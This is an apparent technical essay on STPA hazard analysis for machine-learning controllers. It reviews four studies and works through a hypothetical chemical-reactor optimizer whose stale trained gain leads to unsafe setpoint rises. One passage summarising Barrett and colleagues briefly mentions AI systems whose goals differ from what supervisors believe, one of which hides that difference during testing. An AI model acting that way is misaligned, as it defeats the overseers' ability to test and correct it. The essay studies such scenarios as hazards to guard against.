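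The team drew the network, the filter, the monitor and the people as separate boxes and examined the signals between them, including 17 in the wingman. For each signal, they asked what would happen if it was missing, wrong or badly timed. The analysis showed that the design needed more feedback between the crew and the automation. It also led to a new check on any changed test range boundary before it reaches the filter.

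Their safeguards mostly protect the state belief. For example, if the lead aircraft reports the wrong rate of turn, the wingman will mispredict its path, so both aircraft must check that the reported value is plausible. In a plant, such checks could catch a broken thermometer but would miss a change of catalyst, which leaves every reading accurate.

The filter has a dynamics belief of its own. Let *h* be the distance from a safety limit. The filter accepts a command *u* only if

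*a* + *b* × *u* + *α*(*h*) ≥ 0

where *a* is the rate at which *h* would change without the command, *b* is the effect of each unit of command on that rate, and *α*(*h*) is an allowance that shrinks to zero at the limit. The filter therefore lets the aircraft approach the limit quickly from far away but only slowly from nearby. The number *b* is a gain, and engineers have to get it from a model of the aircraft.

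A simplified version for the hypothetical reactor shows how much a wrong gain matters. Suppose a filter lets each move use up a share *p* of the remaining distance to the 450-degree limit, then waits for the reactor to settle. If the filter assumes a gain of *K*(est) and the true gain is *K*, the distance after each move is

*h*(next) = *h* × (1 − *p* × *K*/*K*(est))

The peak starts at 435 °C, and the filter's estimate of the gain is 1.5 when the true gain is 2.5. If *p* is 1, the filter lets the inlet rise by 10 degrees and the peak goes to 460. If *p* is one half, the peak goes to 447.5, then 449.6, and never reaches the limit of 450. A filter that uses half the remaining distance to the limit per move can thus tolerate a true gain up to twice its estimate.

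If the gain has the wrong sign, the filter will calculate that every increase in the setpoint leads away from the limit, so it will never block one. Hobbs and colleagues intend the filter to be completely independent of the network. In a plant, that independence has to extend to the data used to determine the gain, or the filter will repeat the optimizer's error, as an outdated digital twin would.

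### Beliefs traced to training

An analysis of signals during operation can't explain how a network learned something false before it was installed. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, propose an extension, DeepSTPA, to cover this. It adds data preparation, training and evaluation to the control structure, and treats the developers as controllers whose decisions can be unsafe. It also treats each layer of the network as a separate function.

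Qi and colleagues use the example of an automatic emergency brake trained by reinforcement learning. One unsafe control action they list is a developer's incomplete reward function, which could teach the network to brake badly. Another is a gap between the network's estimates of future reward and the true values, because the network picks the action with the highest estimate. Possible causes of this gap include poor generalisation to new conditions and too few informative rewards.

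The first example is a useful addition because a developer chooses the reward function and an analyst can review it. The second is misplaced under the Handbook's rules. The unsafe control action is the failure to brake when an obstacle is ahead. A false estimate is a reason for that failure, so it belongs in a loss scenario.

The resulting requirements are also rather general, such as making the training data more varied and reusing past experience during training. For a plant optimizer, the first would permit adding another year of closed-loop records with the same false gain. A more useful requirement would name the gain, the operating range and the test that must confirm the gain.

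Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as comprehensive and ordinary STPA as partial, but they also rate DeepSTPA as slower and more difficult. They made the ratings themselves and used another team's analysis of a minimal braking system as the baseline, so the comparison does not show how much other teams would gain from DeepSTPA.

Drawing the training process as a control loop would still help with a plant optimizer. The engineer who retrains the network is a controller, and installing the new weights is the control action. An analyst can then ask what happens if the engineer installs a network trained before a cleaning, or waits until a month after the cleaning to install the new weights. Prediction error on held-back data is poor feedback for deciding whether to install them, and sensitivity tests like those of BCOOLER's team are better.

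### Tests in place of a control structure

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) argue that a network trained end to end has no internal parts that an analyst can examine separately. They replace STPA's control structure with a list of subtasks, test the network on each under increasingly difficult conditions, and use the failures to decide how to retrain it.

They tried this on a simulated drone that had to deliver a package in a forest. The subtasks were take-off and navigation, avoiding obstacles, and landing. They flew the drone past a tree 20 times at each of five wind speeds:

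| Wind (m/s) | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

The decline is clear, but 20 flights give little evidence about the failure rate at the safe end of the range. At the 95 per cent confidence level, 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14 per cent, and 19 out of 20 with a rate of up to 22 per cent. Senczyszyn and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 metres per second.

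This contradicts the paper's own definition of a hazard, under which the drone must stay at least 0.25 metres from any obstacle. The drone came closer than that even in calm air, in flights that counted as successes. A plant test could hide a similar problem if it counted every run without an explosion as a success, including runs that crossed the temperature limit.

Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to avoidance commands of the wrong strength, but do not explain what caused those commands. The network may have had no input from which to work out the wind, which would call for a sensor. Or it may have had one and never learned what wind does to the drone, which would call for more training. They chose more training, with flights at each wind level and a penalty for passing too close, but did not report how the retrained drone performed.

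Tests like these are still the most practical way to examine a direct policy. Engineers could vary a gain in a simulated plant as Senczyszyn and colleagues varied the wind, but they would first have to think of varying that gain, and nobody at Moerdijk thought of varying the catalyst.

### What people believe about the AI

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, consider a human controller supervising a process that contains an AI system, whereas in the first three studies a network controls a machine. They define an AI controller's process model as what it has learned from training, but set aside the case of an AI controller. All six of their process-model scenarios concern people's false beliefs about the AI.

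In two of them, people overestimate or underestimate what the system can do. In another, conditions drift away from the training data and nobody notices that the system has become unreliable. In the remaining three, the system's goals differ from what its supervisors think they are, and in one of these the system hides the difference during testing. Those three are mostly irrelevant to an optimizer that only predicts temperatures and searches for cheap setpoints, though its reward can still leave out something the operators care about.

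The scenario about drifting conditions applies well to a control room. An operator who saw the optimizer handle rich feed for a year may trust it just as much after a change of catalyst. Barrett and colleagues also list model updates, such as an overnight retraining, among the things a supervisor may fail to understand. In both cases, the operator's false belief about the optimizer removes a safeguard against the optimizer's wrong process model.

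### Whether STPA needs changing

| Study | What it adds to STPA | Whose false belief it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | Nothing essential | Mainly any controller that receives a bad signal |
| Qi and colleagues | Training stages and network layers | The network's, traced to its development |
| Senczyszyn and colleagues | Subtasks and tests instead of a control structure | The network's, inferred from its failures |
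| Barrett and colleagues | Prompts for the fourth step | The human supervisor's |

Senczyszyn and colleagues make the strongest case for changing STPA. They say that it assumes an analyst can isolate individual control actions, and that applying it directly to a network would mean analysing every combination of state and action. This may be a problem for a drone, where "avoid the obstacle" is a long series of small motor commands, but a plant optimizer writes a short list of named setpoints. BCOOLER had 12 commands, few enough for an analyst to check each one against the four types of unsafe control action. Hobbs and colleagues did a similar analysis for a network that flies an aircraft.

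Qi and colleagues argue that observing a system in operation can't reveal faults in its data or training. They surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to learning systems, and only two modelled the development process as well as operation. STPA does allow analysts to model both, since Leveson's standard diagram of a safety control structure has one half for development and another for operation, with information passing between them.

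By the survey's classification, 14 of the 31 papers used STPA unmodified and the other 17 combined it with something else. Barrett and colleagues take a middle position, keeping the regular method but giving analysts a table of AI-related causes to consider. Such prompts take little effort to use and can remind a team to ask about retraining or unfamiliar conditions, but they can't supply facts about a particular plant, such as the chromium content of its catalyst.

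For plant optimizers, there is a better case for keeping the first three steps as they are and doing more work in the fourth. The control structure should include the people who select records and retrain the network. A loss scenario should state which gain is wrong, where the error came from and what feedback could have exposed it. If nobody can read the gain from the network, the analyst needs test results to write the scenario with any confidence. This changes the usual timing. Engineers ideally carry out STPA before a system exists, but these tests need a trained network and have to be repeated after each retraining.

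None of the 31 papers in the survey concerned a process plant. Most were about cars, ships and robots, partly because Qi and colleagues searched for papers that mentioned machine learning, learning-enabled systems or robotics. A paper on neural control of a refinery might use none of those terms. Qi and colleagues also cite work that adapts STPA's ideas to process hazards and industrial control systems, but that work is outside their survey of learning systems. None of the four studies repeated the most useful part of the fertilizer comparison, which was giving a team a real system with a known flaw and seeing whether they could find it without being told.

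## A worked analysis of an optimizer with a stale model

The hypothetical reactor with the new catalyst is simple enough to take through the whole fourth step of STPA. The analysis starts from one unsafe control action:

*The optimizer raises the inlet setpoint when, with the catalyst now in the bed, the rise will take the peak temperature above 450 °C.*

The hazard is a peak temperature above 450 °C. STPA requires the context to describe the real reactor, not the network's prediction. If the peak is at 435 °C, raising the inlet temperature by 8 °C would bring the peak to 447 °C with the old catalyst and 455 °C with the new one. The command and the readings are the same in both cases, so only the context, here the catalyst, determines whether the command is unsafe.

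This context is harder to measure than the one in the Mars Polar Lander example, where a radar altimeter can show that the spacecraft is in the air. No thermometer can measure the effect of a rise before the optimizer makes it.

Suppose the optimizer searches over a learned predictor every ten minutes and corrects its predictions for offset. It receives the peak temperature from fixed sensors in the bed, the gas flow, the inlet setpoint, and whether the inlet loop is in automatic. It does not receive the feed composition or the measured inlet temperature. The bed has no cooling of its own.

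### Beliefs behind the unsafe rise

To find the beliefs that could explain a command, Leveson and Thomas suggest considering the process's present and past states, its dynamics, the controller's own earlier actions, and the sensors and actuators. For this reactor, five beliefs could produce the unsafe rise.

| Belief | What could make it false | Input that could reveal the truth |
|---|---|---|
| The peak is at 435 °C | A hotter spot between the sensors | None |
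| Each inlet degree adds 1.5 degrees to the peak | A more active catalyst | The peak's response to earlier moves |
| The catalyst's type and age match the training records | A reload during a shutdown | None |
| The inlet gas reaches its setpoint within ten minutes | A retuned inlet loop | None, though the DCS measures the inlet temperature |
| Earlier rises have had their full effect | A slow loop or a slow bed | None, for the same reason |

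The gaps in the last column need different remedies. The DCS already measures the inlet temperature, so engineers could connect that reading to the optimizer with little work. Detecting a hot spot between sensors requires another sensor.

The maintenance log probably records which catalyst is in use, but connecting the log to the network would not be enough. A network trained on data from only one catalyst can't have learned what a different entry means, so engineers would have to write ordinary code that acts on the entry. The readings reflect the catalyst's stronger response, but no part of this software uses them to revise the gain.

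### Thomas's newer scenario procedure

The Handbook's way of finding scenarios is to work backward from the unsafe control action. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (2024), Thomas responds to a complaint that this feels ad hoc beside the strict wording of unsafe control actions. In the newer procedure, analysts write a few broad scenarios in fixed wording and look for solutions to them. Only then do they work out detailed causes and more specific solutions. The broad scenarios fall into four classes:

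1. Unsafe controller behaviour: the controller gives the unsafe command although an input correctly indicates the context.
2. Unsafe feedback: the context is true, but the controller's inputs do not adequately indicate it.
3. Unsafe control path: the controller does not give the command, but the process receives it anyway.
4. Unsafe process behaviour: the process does not receive the command but behaves as if it had.

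In a control-path scenario, the optimizer sends an inlet temperature setpoint of 353 °C, but the DCS still applies the 358 °C setpoint from before the shutdown. In a process-behaviour scenario, the setpoint does not change, but richer feed pushes the reactor's peak temperature over the limit. A full STPA would cover both scenarios, but both can occur even when the optimizer's process model is correct.

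Looking for solutions early can save a lot of work. For the Mars lander, Thomas derives the requirement that the software must not cut the thrusters without an active landing indication. An analyst can write that requirement without knowing why the computer might cut them too soon. Similarly, an analyst who knows nothing about the network can require the reactor's DCS to reject any rise that could take the peak over its limit at the highest gain the plant's chemists consider possible.

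To find detailed causes, the analyst asks specialists how the true context and the misleading reading could occur together. For the lander, the analyst would ask how the legs could vibrate strongly in mid-air, and an engineer who knew when the legs unfold could have answered. For the reactor, the analyst would ask how each extra degree at the inlet could raise the peak temperature more than before while every reading stays in its usual range. A catalyst specialist would probably think of a new catalyst at once.

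This is an advantage over tests in a simulator, where somebody must first think of varying the catalyst. But the answers still depend on what the specialists know. If an analyst at Moerdijk had asked how ethylbenzene could react with the catalyst and heat it, the specialists would have said that it couldn't.

Thomas lists 14 applications of the procedure, mostly to aircraft, cars and software, and reports that every one uncovered critical scenarios that earlier work had missed. None was in a chemical plant. A second analysis by any method might have found something new, so these results don't show how much the procedure itself contributed. Thomas acknowledges that the procedure has more rules and takes longer to teach.

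### Five loss scenarios

According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake at this stage is to list single factors, such as "sensor failure", instead of scenarios. A list doesn't show how the factors combine. A full scenario for the reactor has to connect the plant's true condition to the unsafe rise and explain why the optimizer's process model was wrong.

In the *unseen catalyst* scenario, a crew loads a more active catalyst and records the change in a maintenance log that isn't connected to the optimizer. After the restart, the optimizer still runs on weights trained on data from the old catalyst. It corrects its predictions by 15 degrees, as it used to on rich-feed days, and orders the 8-degree rise that takes the peak to 455 degrees.

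Leveson and Thomas describe a similar flaw in devices that restart after maintenance as if the process had not changed. They also mention TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, which starts up with default values for an aircraft on the ground even if a pilot reboots it in flight. An optimizer's trained weights are the same kind of default.

In the *misread response* scenario, the optimizer receives evidence of the change but misreads it. Operators restart with the inlet at 348 °C and the peak at 430 °C, and they cap the optimizer's first increase in inlet temperature at 2 degrees. The peak rises to 435 °C instead of the predicted 433 °C. The optimizer adds the extra 2 degrees to its offset and leaves the gain at 1.5. The operators see nothing alarming and remove the cap, and the optimizer's next increase takes the peak to 455 °C.

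In the *bad retraining* scenario, an engineer knows about the new catalyst and retrains the network on records made since the restart. During that time, cautious operators lowered the inlet by half a degree for each degree that the peak was too high, and seldom moved it for any other reason. Suppose the disturbances had a variance of 4 and the unrelated moves a variance of 1.25. The earlier formula for closed-loop records then gives an estimated gain of

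(2.5 × 1.25 − 0.5 × 4) / (1.25 + 0.5² × 4) = 0.5

The new network predicts the held-back records well, so the engineer installs it. The peak is 12 degrees below its target of 447, and the optimizer calculates that it can raise the inlet by 24 degrees. Because the true gain is 2.5, that would take the peak to 495. The optimizer is therefore more dangerous after retraining than it was with the stale model.

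In the *slow loop* scenario, the network has the correct gain, and the optimizer can raise the inlet by only 2 degrees at a time. During the shutdown, a technician retuned the inlet loop to respond more gently, and the peak now takes more than half an hour to react to a new setpoint. Ten minutes after the first rise, the peak still reads 435 instead of the predicted 440. The optimizer corrects for a cooler bed than expected by ordering another 2 degrees. By the time the peak starts to move, the optimizer has ordered four rises, which together take the peak to 455.

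In the *hidden hot spot* scenario, the crew packs the new pellets unevenly. Gas moves slowly through one part of the bed, which becomes 8 degrees hotter than the bed at the nearest sensor. The sensors correctly read 435, but the true peak is 443. An optimizer with the correct gain raises the inlet temperature by 4.8 degrees, which brings the sensor readings to 447 and the hot spot to 455. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar case of accurate but misleading feedback, in which an aircraft's measured wheel speed is zero because the wheels are locked, although the aircraft is still moving.

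### Where stale weights fit among the four reasons

Three of these scenarios each fit one of the Handbook's four reasons for a flawed process model fairly well. In the misread response, the controller misinterprets correct feedback. In the slow loop, feedback arrives late, and for the hidden hot spot, the necessary feedback does not exist.

The unseen catalyst is hard to classify because two of the reasons seem to apply. One could say that the software misinterpreted correct readings by attributing the 15-degree difference to rich feed, or that it lacked necessary feedback because no signal identified the catalyst. If the software misinterpreted the readings, engineers should change how it uses them, but if feedback was missing, they have to supply new information.

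A practical test for whether feedback is missing or misinterpreted is whether an ideal observer with the same inputs could have detected the change. Before the inlet temperature moves, the feedback is missing, because rich feed over the old catalyst would produce the same readings. After several moves, the bed's response contains the evidence, so an optimizer that keeps the old gain is misinterpreting correct feedback. The same stale weights can therefore fall into either category, depending on how long the plant has run. Distinguishing a gain of 2.5 from 1.5 at two standard errors takes about eight 2-degree moves, because the settled peak also varies by about 2 degrees for unrelated reasons.

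Bad retraining doesn't fit any of the four reasons, at least for the optimizer, because the optimizer got its false gain from the new weights and not from a reading. When a scenario traces back to another controller's unsafe command, Thomas advises analysts to record that command in the third step and analyse it too. Here the other controller is the engineer, and the new unsafe control action is "The engineer installs a retrained network when its inlet gain is far below the reactor's." This action does fit one of the four reasons, because the engineer received an accurate figure for prediction error and misinterpreted it as evidence that the gain was correct.

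A table in Thomas's *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (2024) suits weights better because it covers how a process model is updated. The controller may not update the model, or may still be using an initial default. It may update the model wrongly, too early or too late, or stop or continue updating at the wrong time. For the reactor, nobody might retrain the network after the reload, or an engineer might do it a month late. Nightly retraining might also keep using the old catalyst's records long after the catalyst was replaced. Each of these events has a date and a person responsible, so it leads more directly to a requirement than "misinterpreted feedback" does.

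### Requirements, and what each leaves open

The limit in the DCS needs a number. Suppose the chemists consider 3 the highest possible gain for any catalyst that the plant might buy. The DCS then allows a rise of at most

(447 − measured peak) / 3

which is 4 degrees at a measured peak of 435. The table shows the true peak that results in each scenario, counting all four rises for the slow loop and a single rise for the others.

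| Scenario | Peak without the limit (°C) | Peak with the limit (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen catalyst | 455 | 445 |
| Misread response | 455 | 445 |
| Bad retraining | 495 | 445 |
| Slow loop | 455 | 455 |
| Hidden hot spot | 455 | 453 |

The limit works in the first three scenarios because it doesn't use the network's gain. It fails in the other two because it uses the same measured peak as the optimizer, and that measurement is out of date in one scenario and too low in the other. The limit also depends on the chemists' figure. If a catalyst had a gain of 4, the permitted rise would take the peak to 451.

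For the slow loop, the DCS should block a further rise until the measured inlet temperature has reached its setpoint and the peak has then been steady for half an hour. The plant also needs the size limit, because this rule does not prevent a single rise that is too large. For the hidden hot spot, staff can fit extra sensors while the reactor is open and compare their readings with those of the fixed sensors during the restart. If the largest gap is 8 degrees, the limit on the fixed sensors should drop from 450 to 442. This comparison would not reveal a hot spot that the extra sensors also miss or one that forms later.

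Engineers should also test any new weights before installing them. As BCOOLER's team did, they can hold the readings fixed, change one command and look at the predicted effect. In this reactor's uncooled bed, an extra degree at the inlet warms the gas downstream by at least a degree, because the heat carries through and the faster reaction adds to it. A predicted gain below 1 must therefore be wrong, which rules out the retrained network's 0.5. The stale gain of 1.5 still passes because it is physically reasonable and was once correct. The test also can't help with the slow loop or the hot spot, where the gain is right.

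A plant can deal with stale weights by restricting the optimizer after maintenance. If the log shows that a crew has opened the reactor or a technician has retuned the inlet loop, the DCS should automatically limit the optimizer to small, widely spaced rises. Plants in the United States already have a place to record such events. According to *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, the federal process safety rule requires written procedures for changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. A plant could add a question about learned controllers to its change form. This would still miss a change that nobody recognises as one, like the new pellets at Moerdijk that arrived under the old product name.

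Switching the optimizer off completely is simpler but not necessarily safer, because the operators who take over the setpoint may also assume that each extra degree at the inlet adds 1.5 degrees to the peak, as it used to.

While the restriction is in force, operators can measure the new gain with supervised test moves. They might start each test with the peak no higher than 440 and change the inlet by 2 degrees. Eight such moves would give a gain of about 2.5 with a standard error of 0.5. That is enough to reject the old gain, but the true value could plausibly be as high as 3.5, which is above the gain used to set the DCS limit. Until further tests narrow the range, the DCS should use 3.5, which reduces the permitted rise from 4 degrees to 3.4. The tests don't reveal a hot spot, and the bed may respond more strongly near its limit than it did at 440.

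The last requirement is that the optimizer returns to full authority only after three checks. The network's gain must agree with the test moves, a technician must have measured how long the inlet loop takes to settle, and staff must have compared the extra sensors with the fixed ones. Someone without responsibility for production should then sign the record. These checks only cover the reactor's condition on one day, so they do not protect against later gradual changes in the catalyst.

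STPA continues after the requirements are listed. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies the method to software that uses machine learning, describes repeating the analysis on the modified control structure. This matters because new safeguards can cause new hazards. For example, if the DCS limited cuts as well as rises, it could block a large cut when the peak was already at 455, so the limits must apply only to rises.

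The designers of TCAS had a similar problem. They let pilots suppress its avoidance instructions during takeoff and on close parallel approaches, when they could be distracting, and safety then depended on pilots not using that setting at other times. The reactor's operators could likewise restore the optimizer's full authority too early.

### Assumption-based leading indicators

All these requirements rest on assumptions that may stop being true. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, proposes monitoring those assumptions. Her leading indicators are warning signs that a safety-related assumption has failed or is weakening. Engineers record the assumption, how and when someone will check it, and what to do if it fails. They decide on the response in advance because people under pressure tend to explain warnings away.

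Leveson borrows several terms from a planning method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army. *Shaping actions* keep an assumption true, such as a purchase specification that fixes the catalyst's activity. *Hedging actions* prepare for the assumption failing, such as an automatic shutdown. A *signpost* is a foreseeable event that triggers a review, such as a catalyst reload. *Assumption checking* is a search for failures that nobody foresaw, for example through a monthly test move.

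Numbers in a requirement are a good place to look for assumptions. Leveson and Thomas give the example of TCAS, which must handle aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots. That figure is based on the assumption that no airliner flies faster than 600 knots. In the reactor, the 3-degree margin below the limit is enough only if the sensors read within 3 degrees of the temperature at the hottest point.

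| Assumption | Change that breaks it | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each inlet degree adds at most 3 degrees to the peak | A more active catalyst | A reload, or a supplier's analysis outside the approved range | Restrict the optimizer and make test moves |
| A large offset means rich feed | A more active catalyst | A large offset while the laboratory reports ordinary feed | Block rises and measure the gain |
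| The inlet reaches its setpoint within ten minutes | A retuned loop or a sticking valve | The measured inlet temperature arrives late | Block rises until a technician has checked the loop |
| The sensors are within 3 degrees of the hottest point | Uneven packing | Sensors at the same depth begin to disagree | Lower the limit on the fixed sensors |
| Nobody restores full authority before the checks are complete | Pressure to make up lost production | Full authority without a signed test record | Restrict the optimizer and review the decision independently |

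Leveson would include any assumption that could plausibly fail during the plant's lifetime, without estimating how likely it is to fail, because many accidents involve hazards that someone had dismissed as improbable. The list could be very long, but Leveson says that good design takes care of most assumptions and that many of the rest need checking only at signposts. An early version of the method, applied to a NASA safety organisation, produced a list of 250 risks. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia, the Space Shuttle programme was collecting 600 measurements a month, and none of them helped to predict the accident.

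There is still little evidence that such indicators work. Leveson reports that Dokas and colleagues used a related method at a drinking-water plant and identified 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the staff. The plant adopted 14. This suggests that the staff found the signs useful, but it does not show that they prevented accidents.

In the 2026 paper, Leveson argues that an indicator of changes in the catalyst could have controlled the risk at Moerdijk. This would have worked only if the response to a change included a new test with ethylbenzene.

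The reactor's offset correction can hide a new catalyst by adjusting for its effects, so engineers should monitor the size of the correction as well as the corrected prediction error. Leveson describes a similar loss of warning at the pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Before the disastrous leak of 1984, the plant turned off the refrigeration for a toxic chemical and raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm to match, which removed an early warning.
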